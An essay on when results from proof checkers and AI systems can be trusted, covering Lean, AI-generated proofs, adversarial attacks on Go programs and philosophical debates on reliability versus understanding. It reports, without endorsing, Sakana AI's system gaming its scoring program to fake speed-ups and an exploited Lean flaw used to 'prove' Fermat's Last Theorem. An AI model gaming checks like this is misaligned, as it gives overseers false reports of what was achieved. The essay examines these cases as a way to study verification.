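In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair whose first part proves P and whose second part proves Q. A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a program that takes any such pair and swaps its parts. Whatever P and Q are about, Lean works out what type of object the program returns and accepts the proof because that type matches "Q and P". If the program returned the pair unswapped, Lean would reject it because the types would not match.

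A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does this matching. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, explains that the kernel goes through a file theorem by theorem, infers the type of each proof and compares it with the statement. Programs called tactics help people find proofs, and an AI system can write proofs too. The Lean manual notes that bugs in tactics don't threaten the result, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. So it doesn't matter how opaque the search for a proof was, as long as the kernel is sound.

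If a bug in the kernel let someone prove a contradiction, they could then prove any statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes such bugs as rare but not unknown. The usual protection is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

The Lean manual recommends stricter checks when there is more reason for suspicion.

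| Check | What it can catch | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Gaps in the proof of this theorem | The files it relies on, and any assumptions they add |
| A list of the axioms used | Gaps elsewhere, and added assumptions | The honesty of whoever wrote those files |
| Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel | Programs that slip in unchecked theorems | That nobody has tampered with the files or with how Lean reads the statement |
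| Comparing the result with a separately written statement, and using outside checkers | Deliberate deception | Lean's logic, the comparison software, and the statement itself |

The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the last check for them.

The security firm Trail of Bits showed why in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in how Lean cut up text. When a program asked for one character at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logic gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. The firm combined the two answers to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor displayed its tick marks. The second check in the table would have exposed the trick,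 because the list of axioms included an extra one that made Lean trust the compiled code. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about unreadable proofs long before AI could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ.

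They supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of some 1,500 arrangements of regions, and a computer showed that none of them could occur in it. Roughly, anyone who found one of these arrangements could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and turn that colouring into one for the original, so the original would not have needed five.

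Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer. *Proofs Versus Experiments* reports that some mathematicians also disliked the proof's lack of structure and elegance. They had hoped for an argument that would explain why four colours are enough, and a list of cases didn't explain it.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different objection in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. Nobody had done that for the four-color theorem. People believed it partly because they trusted that a computer had run a program correctly, which is the kind of evidence an experiment provides. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem as proved had changed what "proof" means.

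Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician. Simon proves so many important theorems that other Martians come to accept results he states without proof, and write "Simon says" as the justification. Tymoczko asked why "the computer says" is any better if "Simon says" isn't a proof.

Formal checking is a partial answer. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier (2008) rewrote the whole proof, including the computer's calculations, for a proof checker called Coq. People then needed to review only the statement of the theorem, because Coq had checked the other 99.8% of the text. The Martians had to trust Simon without ever seeing his reasoning, but with a proof checker they could have inspected a small set of rules, written a second checker and run the proof again.

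This still depends partly on experience, since the hardware could fail, but human checking can fail too. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took another year to fix, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. Tymoczko was right that the evidence is partly experimental, but that doesn't make it weaker than the evidence of a careful reader. No amount of checking answers the older complaint that the proof doesn't explain the theorem.

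### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the function is a complex number with real part exactly ½. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean.

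Nautilus puts the argument's length at roughly 250,000 pages. A mathematician who followed 40 pages every working day would need about 25 years to finish. Alpöge had not mastered all of it either. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he presented the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

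The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file. Several checkers then accepted that file, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory. These proofs matter because independent programs could all share a fault in the logic they implement.

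They also had to make sure that the code proved the right statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Specialists had examined that statement, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof because it was written first. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks, which covered all 175,187 files in the library.

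Anthropic had completed a similar project in August, when Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says the proof has 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Specialists had understood Wiles's corrected proof for about three decades, so the new file only made them more certain of it, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis the certainty came before the understanding.

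### What exactly did the computer check?

A proof checker confirms the statement that someone typed, which may not be the one they meant. Suppose a student wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "every even number above 2 and below 2". No number fits that description, so the claim is vacuously true, and the checker will accept a one-line proof. A real mistake is more likely to be in a definition, and much harder to spot.

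Even a correct statement may be narrower than people assume. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of its code, states that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. The official problem allows this as one form of answer, but someone who read only the headlines could easily miss the outside force, and running the checker would not reveal the oversight.

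OpenAI released both the Lean code and a paper in ordinary mathematical language. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they contain different arguments.

They explain how this can happen with a small example. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this fact, which factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That factorisation is wrong, because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The user asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and produced a valid proof. The proof passed Lean's check, but that didn't support the user's argument.

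An AI system that translates a proof into Lean typically revises its code until the checker accepts it. The checker tests only whether the code proves the theorem, so it accepts any valid proof. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

One of the differences in the Navier–Stokes work concerns an estimate in a lemma, a smaller result used on the way to the main theorem. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest value that a function *F*, or any of its derivatives up to order *m*, takes anywhere. Let *N*⁻¹*F* be the function, with an average of zero, whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*. The two versions are

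paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C* and *K* are constants that don't depend on *F*. The Lean version is weaker because it needs to know about one more derivative of *F*.

The extra derivative comes from a different method. Both arguments break the function into waves, one for each point *k* of a two-dimensional grid, and add up a bound for each wave. In the paper, the bounds shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. The number of grid points at a distance of about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean code uses a fourth power instead of a cube, which also gives a finite total but requires one more derivative. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in an estimate of the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

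They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere has no machine-checked proof of it, and would have to check the argument by hand.

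Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer can translate every text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity can require the answer to an unsolvable problem. This doesn't prevent people from comparing one paper with one program, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### Certified and intelligible proofs

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two senses of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of valid steps that a mechanical procedure can check. In the intelligible sense, it is an argument that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use to make further progress. Proofs used to meet both definitions, because no human could construct an enormous chain of steps without first having some idea of why the theorem was true. AI systems can now produce proofs that meet only the logical definition.

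De Toffoli and Duede use "answer" for a result that is only certified, and "solution" for a proof that is both certified and intelligible. In September they were unsure whether OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes would turn out to be a solution. They think the opposite failing, understanding without a certified proof, is at least as serious. For example, the mathematician William Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional shapes, but published such incomplete proofs that two critics thought the insight risked becoming a roadblock for others.

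Buzzard told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part, and that mathematicians accept this. That may make the contrast less sharp, but someone can still explain each part of such a paper, while there may be no one who can explain large stretches of the Riemann proof.

A certificate can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own proofs and asked others to check it in Lean. According to the Lean project's slides (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant in getting through a "thick jungle". Lean showed the team which steps they could safely remove.

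Uncertified AI proofs are a greater worry. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. It has retracted some of them because of mistakes, according to Nautilus. Terence Tao of UCLA told Live Science that bad writing used to reveal weak mathematicians, but that AI arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

### A strange move that won and strange moves that lost

Most answers have no formal proof. In a game, people can at least see who wins.

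In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where hardly any professional would have played at that stage. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous year, was also surprised but soon called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

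Three days later, AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Lee played an unexpected move 78 in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo answered badly, then made a series of moves, from 87 to 101, that seemed to achieve nothing. After move 37, people had reason to hesitate before calling these moves mistakes. But DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, posted during the game that AlphaGo had become confused and that his team was in trouble. In a review for the site Go Game Guru, David Ormerod described the moves as typical errors of programs that search the way AlphaGo did.

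Hassabis could see AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances, which the commentators could not. The estimate was about 70% at move 79 and collapsed around move 87. That was a useful warning, but it came eight moves late, so a program's confidence can't replace an outside check.

Commentators can also misjudge a program by using the wrong standard. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning, however small the margin. Suppose one move gives a 95% chance of winning by a point or two, and another gives an 85% chance of winning by 20. A professional who counts territory may think the first move throws away points, though it gives AlphaGo a better chance of winning.

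The result of one game is weak evidence about any one move, since a player can win despite a blunder. To test move 37, researchers could have strong programs finish the game many times from that position, playing the move in half the games and the best-looking alternative in the other half. If the true difference were two percentage points, they would need about 10,000 games with each move to detect it reliably. They would also have to assume that the programs don't share a weakness that affects the position.

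### An amateur strategy against a superhuman program

That assumption can fail badly. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by normal standards.

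Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups. The opponent then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost all those stones at once. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games with it, without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other strong programs.

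The rules of Go decide when stones are captured, so the mistake was clearly KataGo's. But its record hadn't revealed the weakness. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and sensible opponents rarely create such rings, so the strategy led it into positions unlike those it had usually seen, which is called a distribution shift. A program's record shows only how it does against the opponents it has met, and someone who doesn't know how it judges whether stones are safe can't tell which other opponents to try.

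The fault has proved hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on examples of the trick, another that the researchers trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a Go program they built with a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers, which won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to handle particular rings but not to tell in general when a ring is in danger.

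### Scores that a program can cheat

People have tested the rules of games for centuries, but when researchers write their own scoring program, a high score may only mean that an AI system has found a fault in the program.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system proposed new versions of common operations, and a scoring program checked whether each version gave correct results and measured how long it took. Sakana reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions.

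Other programmers tried the code and found that some of it was not fast. One kernel with a reported speed-up of more than 100 times ran at about a third of the normal speed. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited the scoring program. In some cases the new code could get past the correctness check without doing the work, by using memory where the ordinary version had left the right answers. The company apologised and said it would revise its paper.

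The system did what the score rewarded, without any instruction to cheat. People could have taken its first results for a new principle of programming that nobody yet understood. An independent measurement exposed them, together with some knowledge of how fast the chips can be. If a calculation has to move 3 gigabytes of data through a chip that can move 2,000 gigabytes a second, it will take at least 1.5 milliseconds. If the reported time is 0.1 milliseconds, anyone can tell without reading the code that either the program didn't move all the data or the clock is wrong.

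Proof checkers can be exploited in the same way, since an AI system that searches for anything a checker will accept may find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. Tao told Live Science that AI systems given a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it. The Lean community therefore checked an inert copy of the Riemann proof, so that any harmful code in the original files couldn't affect the check. Lean's kernel also has a much narrower task than Sakana's scoring program, and many people have tried to break it.

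### Answer keys that are wrong

A test with an answer key has the opposite risk, that people will reject a correct answer because the key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics research, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended with 49 correct final answers. Several of these were first marked wrong because they differed from the researchers' solutions, but the errors turned out to be in those solutions.

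When a model gets nearly everything right, most of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, even if the key is fairly good. The physicists could find out which side was wrong because a calculation has steps that people can follow. A specialist who disagrees with a program about an X-ray usually can't compare their own reading with the program's step by step.

Rechecking only the disagreements, however, misses any errors that the model and the key share. Suppose the key is wrong on four questions, and the model makes the same mistake on one of them. Researchers who look into every disagreement will find the other three errors and give the model credit on those questions, but they will miss the fourth. Such a review can raise a model's score but can't lower it. A fairer review would also recheck a random sample of the answers that matched.

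A correct final answer is also only limited evidence that the derivation is correct. Two errors can cancel out, and a model may guess a formula from its likely form. A physicist who wants to use the method on a new problem would still need to go through the steps.

### When there is nothing to compare with

When nobody has a correct answer or will get one in time for it to be useful, people can still ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

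*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. Once neither player can castle, for example, a chess position and its left–right mirror image are equally good for White, so a program should give them the same evaluation. A very strong chess program sometimes gave sharply different evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which records cannot do. A model acting as a judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

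Suppose a chess program gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 50% in its mirror image. The true chance is the same in both, so at least one estimate is wrong by ten percentage points or more. The test doesn't show which one, and both could be wrong.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of landing heads and a 10% chance of landing tails will pass a test that checks whether the two add up to 100%. A model that relies on the same shortcut for every question may also be very consistent.

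*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how serious an inconsistency is by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell the model a ticket for each candidate at 60 cents, where a winning ticket pays a dollar. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. The researchers found that models with fewer such inconsistencies also tended to forecast more accurately. Consistency is therefore a useful guide to which forecaster to trust before the outcomes are known, though it is not evidence that any particular forecast is right.

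DeGrave and colleagues in effect ran a consistency test when they swapped the letters on chest X-rays. The swap didn't change the patient's health, so a network that greatly changed its estimate had to be badly wrong about at least one version of the image. Doctors could detect this error without knowing whether the patient was ill, but they would need another test to determine that.

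## Whether proven reliability can replace understanding

People can often find out how frequently a program is right long before anyone knows why. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to justify relying on it. The case for reliability has three premises:

1. People are justified in relying on an answer if a reliable process produced it.
2. They can show that a process is reliable without understanding it.
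3. Insisting on understanding as well would cost useful answers, and in medicine it would cost lives.

If these are true, a hospital should use a well-tested program whether or not anyone can explain its answers. The case for understanding also has three premises:

1. A good record is evidence only about cases like those on record.
2. Without a theory, nobody can tell which new cases are like the old ones.
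3. Sooner or later, people will use the program on cases that are different.

If these are true, no record is good enough by itself.

### Showing that a process is reliable

According to reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One of Goldman's analogies is a coffee machine. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

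*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this theory to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to follow. In their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Goldman's theory doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for thinking it is, and they describe four sources of such reasons. The last column of this table is not part of their account.

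| Source | What researchers do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements | The equations, and what the measurements mean |
| Robustness analysis | Build several different models and look for results they share | Which differences between models matter |
| A history of successes and failures | Reuse techniques that have worked before | Whether the new problem resembles the old ones |
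| Expert knowledge | Choose the assumptions and judge whether results are plausible | The subject itself |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the strongest source of reliability and expert opinion alone a weak one, but they can't measure how much each contributes. The sources must also be reliable themselves. A simulation that depends on random numbers is worthless if its random-number generator is faulty, however carefully researchers have checked everything else. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks should end.

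One example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other assumed that people within each area mixed evenly. The simulations agreed well on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5–10% more of the population infected. The researchers could trace this difference to the assumption of even mixing because they had chosen that assumption. People who compare two neural networks can't trace differences this way, because they have no list of chosen assumptions to check.

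Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and warns that high scores are not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from other people using more than 1,850 identity photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two groups of photographs. Durán says Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their face. On this account, reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers.

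Durán's verdict is sensible, but critics need some knowledge of the subject to reach it. For example, they must know that a conviction is an imperfect sign of crime and that photographs can differ in ways unrelated to faces. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out lighting, camera angle and clothing, but a researcher can rule out only the differences someone has thought of. So people may be able to show that a process is reliable without understanding how it works, but they usually need to understand a good deal about what it predicts.

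### Treatments that nobody could explain

Medicine provides the best evidence that people can do without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before Vane discovered how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to argue that when doctors choose an AI system, its accuracy should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, because machine learning would have to meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, and those standards don't require a known mechanism.

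London also points out that explanations can harm patients. A false theory can make people feel they don't need a test. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the disease returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those who took the supplements got more cancer and died more often than the control group. The navy's theory about acid in citrus fruit did similar damage.

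Preferring a less accurate system because people can understand it also has a drawback. Suppose an opaque program misses 5% of 10,000 cancers and a simpler one misses 8%. Doctors who use the simpler program will miss 300 more cancers. But this argument applies only where the opaque program is more accurate, and Rudin's work suggests that the difference is often small for data in tables.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because drug trials assign treatment at random, which is why they can do without a theory. In a large trial, the two groups will be much alike in every respect, including ones nobody has thought of, so a clear difference in outcomes almost certainly comes from the treatment. A test on held-out X-rays has no such safeguard, so a model could pass it by relying on a letter in the corner of the image.

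London's conditions for using AI in medicine take this into account. Developers should test a system on data from varied settings, then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals should use it only for the tasks on which it has passed these tests, and keep auditing it. In London's view, the mistake with the pneumonia model would be using it to decide who needs standard care, when its predictions describe patients who receive that care. By these standards, a high score on held-out scans is a promising early result but not enough to justify clinical use.

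### What an explanation is for

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questions whether demanding interpretable algorithms makes sense. Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to an algorithm, so nobody can say whether a given technical fix achieves it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that they should consider other ways to achieve those goals.

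Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of Krishnan's paper, explains why even a complete account of a network's calculation might disappoint. It would be like asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing which of their neurons had fired, which describes what caused the answer but gives no reason to believe it.

Tests that don't require looking inside a program can often replace an explanation of how it works. A regulator who suspects a lending program of discriminating against women can resubmit a thousand applications with only the applicant's sex changed, and count how many decisions change. If other details on the form reveal the applicant's sex, the regulator can also compare how often the program rejects creditworthy men and creditworthy women.

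A decision based on a system that passes such tests may still need moral justification. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, by Smart, James and colleagues, distinguishes this from epistemic justification, which concerns whether people have good grounds for a belief. A bank might have excellent grounds for predicting that an applicant won't repay a loan, yet still owe the applicant a reason that they can dispute.

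Krishnan's argument is convincing for many of the proposed uses of interpretability, but less so for predicting failures under new conditions. A bank, for example, can't test its program on next year's applicants. The argument is also about interpretability, which is narrower than understanding. Even if nobody needs to know how a network calculates a patient's risk, doctors may need to know what is making the patient ill.

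### Using the machine only for hints

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses the old distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it to argue that scientists often don't have to rely on an opaque model's answers. If scientists use a model only to decide where to look, its opacity doesn't weaken the finding, which rests on other evidence.

Duede's clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between two kinds of knot property and trained a network to predict one from the other. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This encouraged mathematicians to look for an exact relation. They stated one as a theorem and proved it, and people can accept the proof without trusting the network.

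Hints can be valuable even if they are often wrong. Suppose 20 of 10,000 compounds would work as a drug, and a laboratory can test only 100. If it chose at random, it would find, on average, one working compound for every 500 it tested. If a model's best 100 suggestions include ten that work, 90 are wrong, but the laboratory finds ten drugs. The wrong suggestions waste some time but don't enter the scientific record as findings.

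Duede's other case, predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur, is weaker. A network published in 2018 did this with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the established theory. Geophysicists then found that three measures of stress in the rock accounted for nearly all of the network's predictions. Duede concludes that the network led them to a better theory.

But Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, point out that the same research group had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 with these stress measures in 2017, without the network. Mignan and Broccardo matched the network, which had 13,451 adjustable numbers, using a formula with two. They then did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.86, using only the distance *r* from the rupture and the average slip *d* along it, both in metres:

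score = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*)).

With a slip of one metre, the score is about 0.71 at 10 kilometres and 0.19 at 100 kilometres. These scores rank places by risk, but they are not probabilities, since only 5.4% of the places that scored above 0.5 had aftershocks.

So geophysicists probably learned less from the network than Duede thought. The case still supports the distinction between discovery and justification, because researchers can test the link between stress and aftershocks without settling whether the network contributed to its discovery.

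*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined, as with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers gave theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions before anyone had tested it on a large scale, so people valued it as more than a source of interesting guesses. Duede accepts that in protein folding, scientists treat a model's output as a finding. When a biologist uses a predicted shape without measuring the protein, the model's opacity matters again.

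Duede's argument therefore shows how to avoid depending on an opaque model, but it doesn't establish that a reliable model can replace understanding. A hospital can avoid this dependence by confirming a flagged scan with a biopsy. It can't when a program predicts that a patient will die within a year, because no test available today can confirm the prediction.

### Which cases are alike

A measured success rate describes a group of cases, and any one case belongs to many groups. Suppose a program is right about 95% of all chest scans, but only 80% of those from portable scanners and 60% of those from portable scanners used on patients over 85. A doctor looking at a portable scan of a 90-year-old needs to know which figure applies. Any group can be narrowed further by adding another fact about the scan, so the doctor can't settle the question by choosing the narrowest one. Ten yes-or-no facts,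 each of which can be yes, no or ignored, define 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups, and many would contain too few patients to give a useful figure.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* considers AI systems that are reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. It argues that describing the process in finer detail will not solve the problem, and that people should not measure reliability over every possible input. They then need some way to decide which range to use.

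A theory can help identify which conditions might make a regularity fail. Someone who knows that portable scanners produce blurrier images, and that blur hides the edge of the lung, has a reason to put portable scans in a separate group and to ignore the day of the week. Once people knew about vitamin C, they could predict that boiling lemon juice would make it less effective against scurvy, without waiting for sailors to fall ill.

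But people can sometimes judge similarity without a theory. If a hospital takes a random sample of 1,000 of its own scans and finds that the program reads 950 of them correctly, the program's accuracy across all the scans they came from is very probably between 93.5% and 96.5%. The hospital can conclude this without knowing anything about lungs, provided someone has established the correct answers. However, the sample doesn't show which patients' scans the program misreads, or how accurate it will be once the hospital buys new scanners.

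Reliability can therefore replace understanding where people want good average performance over a stable population of cases that they can sample. They also need to notice when the population changes, which is easier if errors soon become obvious. A program that sorts letters by postcode meets these requirements. The Go program KataGo seemed to meet them too, until an opponent deliberately created positions that it had rarely encountered.

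Understanding can also mislead, because a theory may be wrong about which cases are alike, as the navy's theory was about lemons and limes. People therefore have to test theories on new cases too, but a theory helps them choose which tests to run.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the real obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to tell us about, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty. On this view, opacity gets too much of the blame.

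The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows the difference between understanding a model and understanding the world. Two kinds of coin sit on a chequerboard. Any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours moves to the nearest empty square, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. Anyone can understand this model completely, but it shows only that mild preferences could segregate a city. Researchers have to study why people move house to find out whether they actually do.

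Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking the model to the world | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, from photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer | Which moles need attention, and perhaps new visual signs |
| Future illnesses, from medical records | Mixed, because the network partly follows doctors' decisions to order tests | Which patterns deserve further study |
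| Sexual orientation, from dating photographs | Weak, because grooming and photographic conventions differ between groups | Almost nothing about the causes of sexual orientation |

The third network had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. Sullivan replies that hormones don't explain how people groom themselves or pose for a dating site.

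This view partly supports both sides. It supports defenders of reliability by holding that people can learn from a network without first examining its inner workings. But it also implies that a high score doesn't provide understanding, and that researchers have to get the missing evidence by studying skin or illness directly.

Opacity can still make that evidence harder to find. If a network detects melanoma from a sign that no dermatologist has described, researchers can't investigate the link between that sign and cancer until they know what the sign is. Sullivan partly allows for this by relying on heat maps and similar tools to rule out networks that respond to the wrong part of a picture. In the later paper *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that people need both stronger outside tests and more transparency when mistakes would be more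 serious.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has identified the wrong gap. Schelling invented his model and then needed evidence that it applied to real cities, whereas a trained network starts from real data. Jensen argues that people instead lack knowledge of the causes behind the relations the network finds, and calls this mechanism uncertainty. This fits aspirin well, because the link between the drug and pain relief was never in doubt, but it fits the dating photographs less well, because it is unclear whether the network has found anything about faces. An unexplained prediction can have either problem, and the two need different remedies. New photographs taken under uniform conditions could show whether faces matter, but only biology could explain why.

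### If AI were better at science than anyone

So far, understanding has mattered mainly as a way to avoid mistakes, so it would matter less if machines stopped making them. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that it would still matter. They assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than human scientists, and imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without saying why. They say people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on it would have lost the shared grasp of how and why the world works that science exists to provide. In their account, a community can use this grasp to explain, predict and contest claims, and passes it on to new members.

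They offer three reasons to value understanding. The first is that grasping why something is true is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The second is that understanding lets people notice and correct failures, including those of the systems they rely on. The third is collective self-determination, because a society that can't contest its machines' outputs is not really deciding its own future.

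Heidari and Mohseni accept that the practical reason would carry less weight if people could confirm independently that AI systems were reliable and pursued human aims. The argument from self-determination would still apply, but it may require too much. Citizens already vote on nuclear power without understanding reactors, and they mostly need an honest account of the consequences. Heidari and Mohseni could answer that someone has to be able to tell whether the account is honest. That is a good reason to keep some people who understand reactors, but it doesn't show that people must understand every result.

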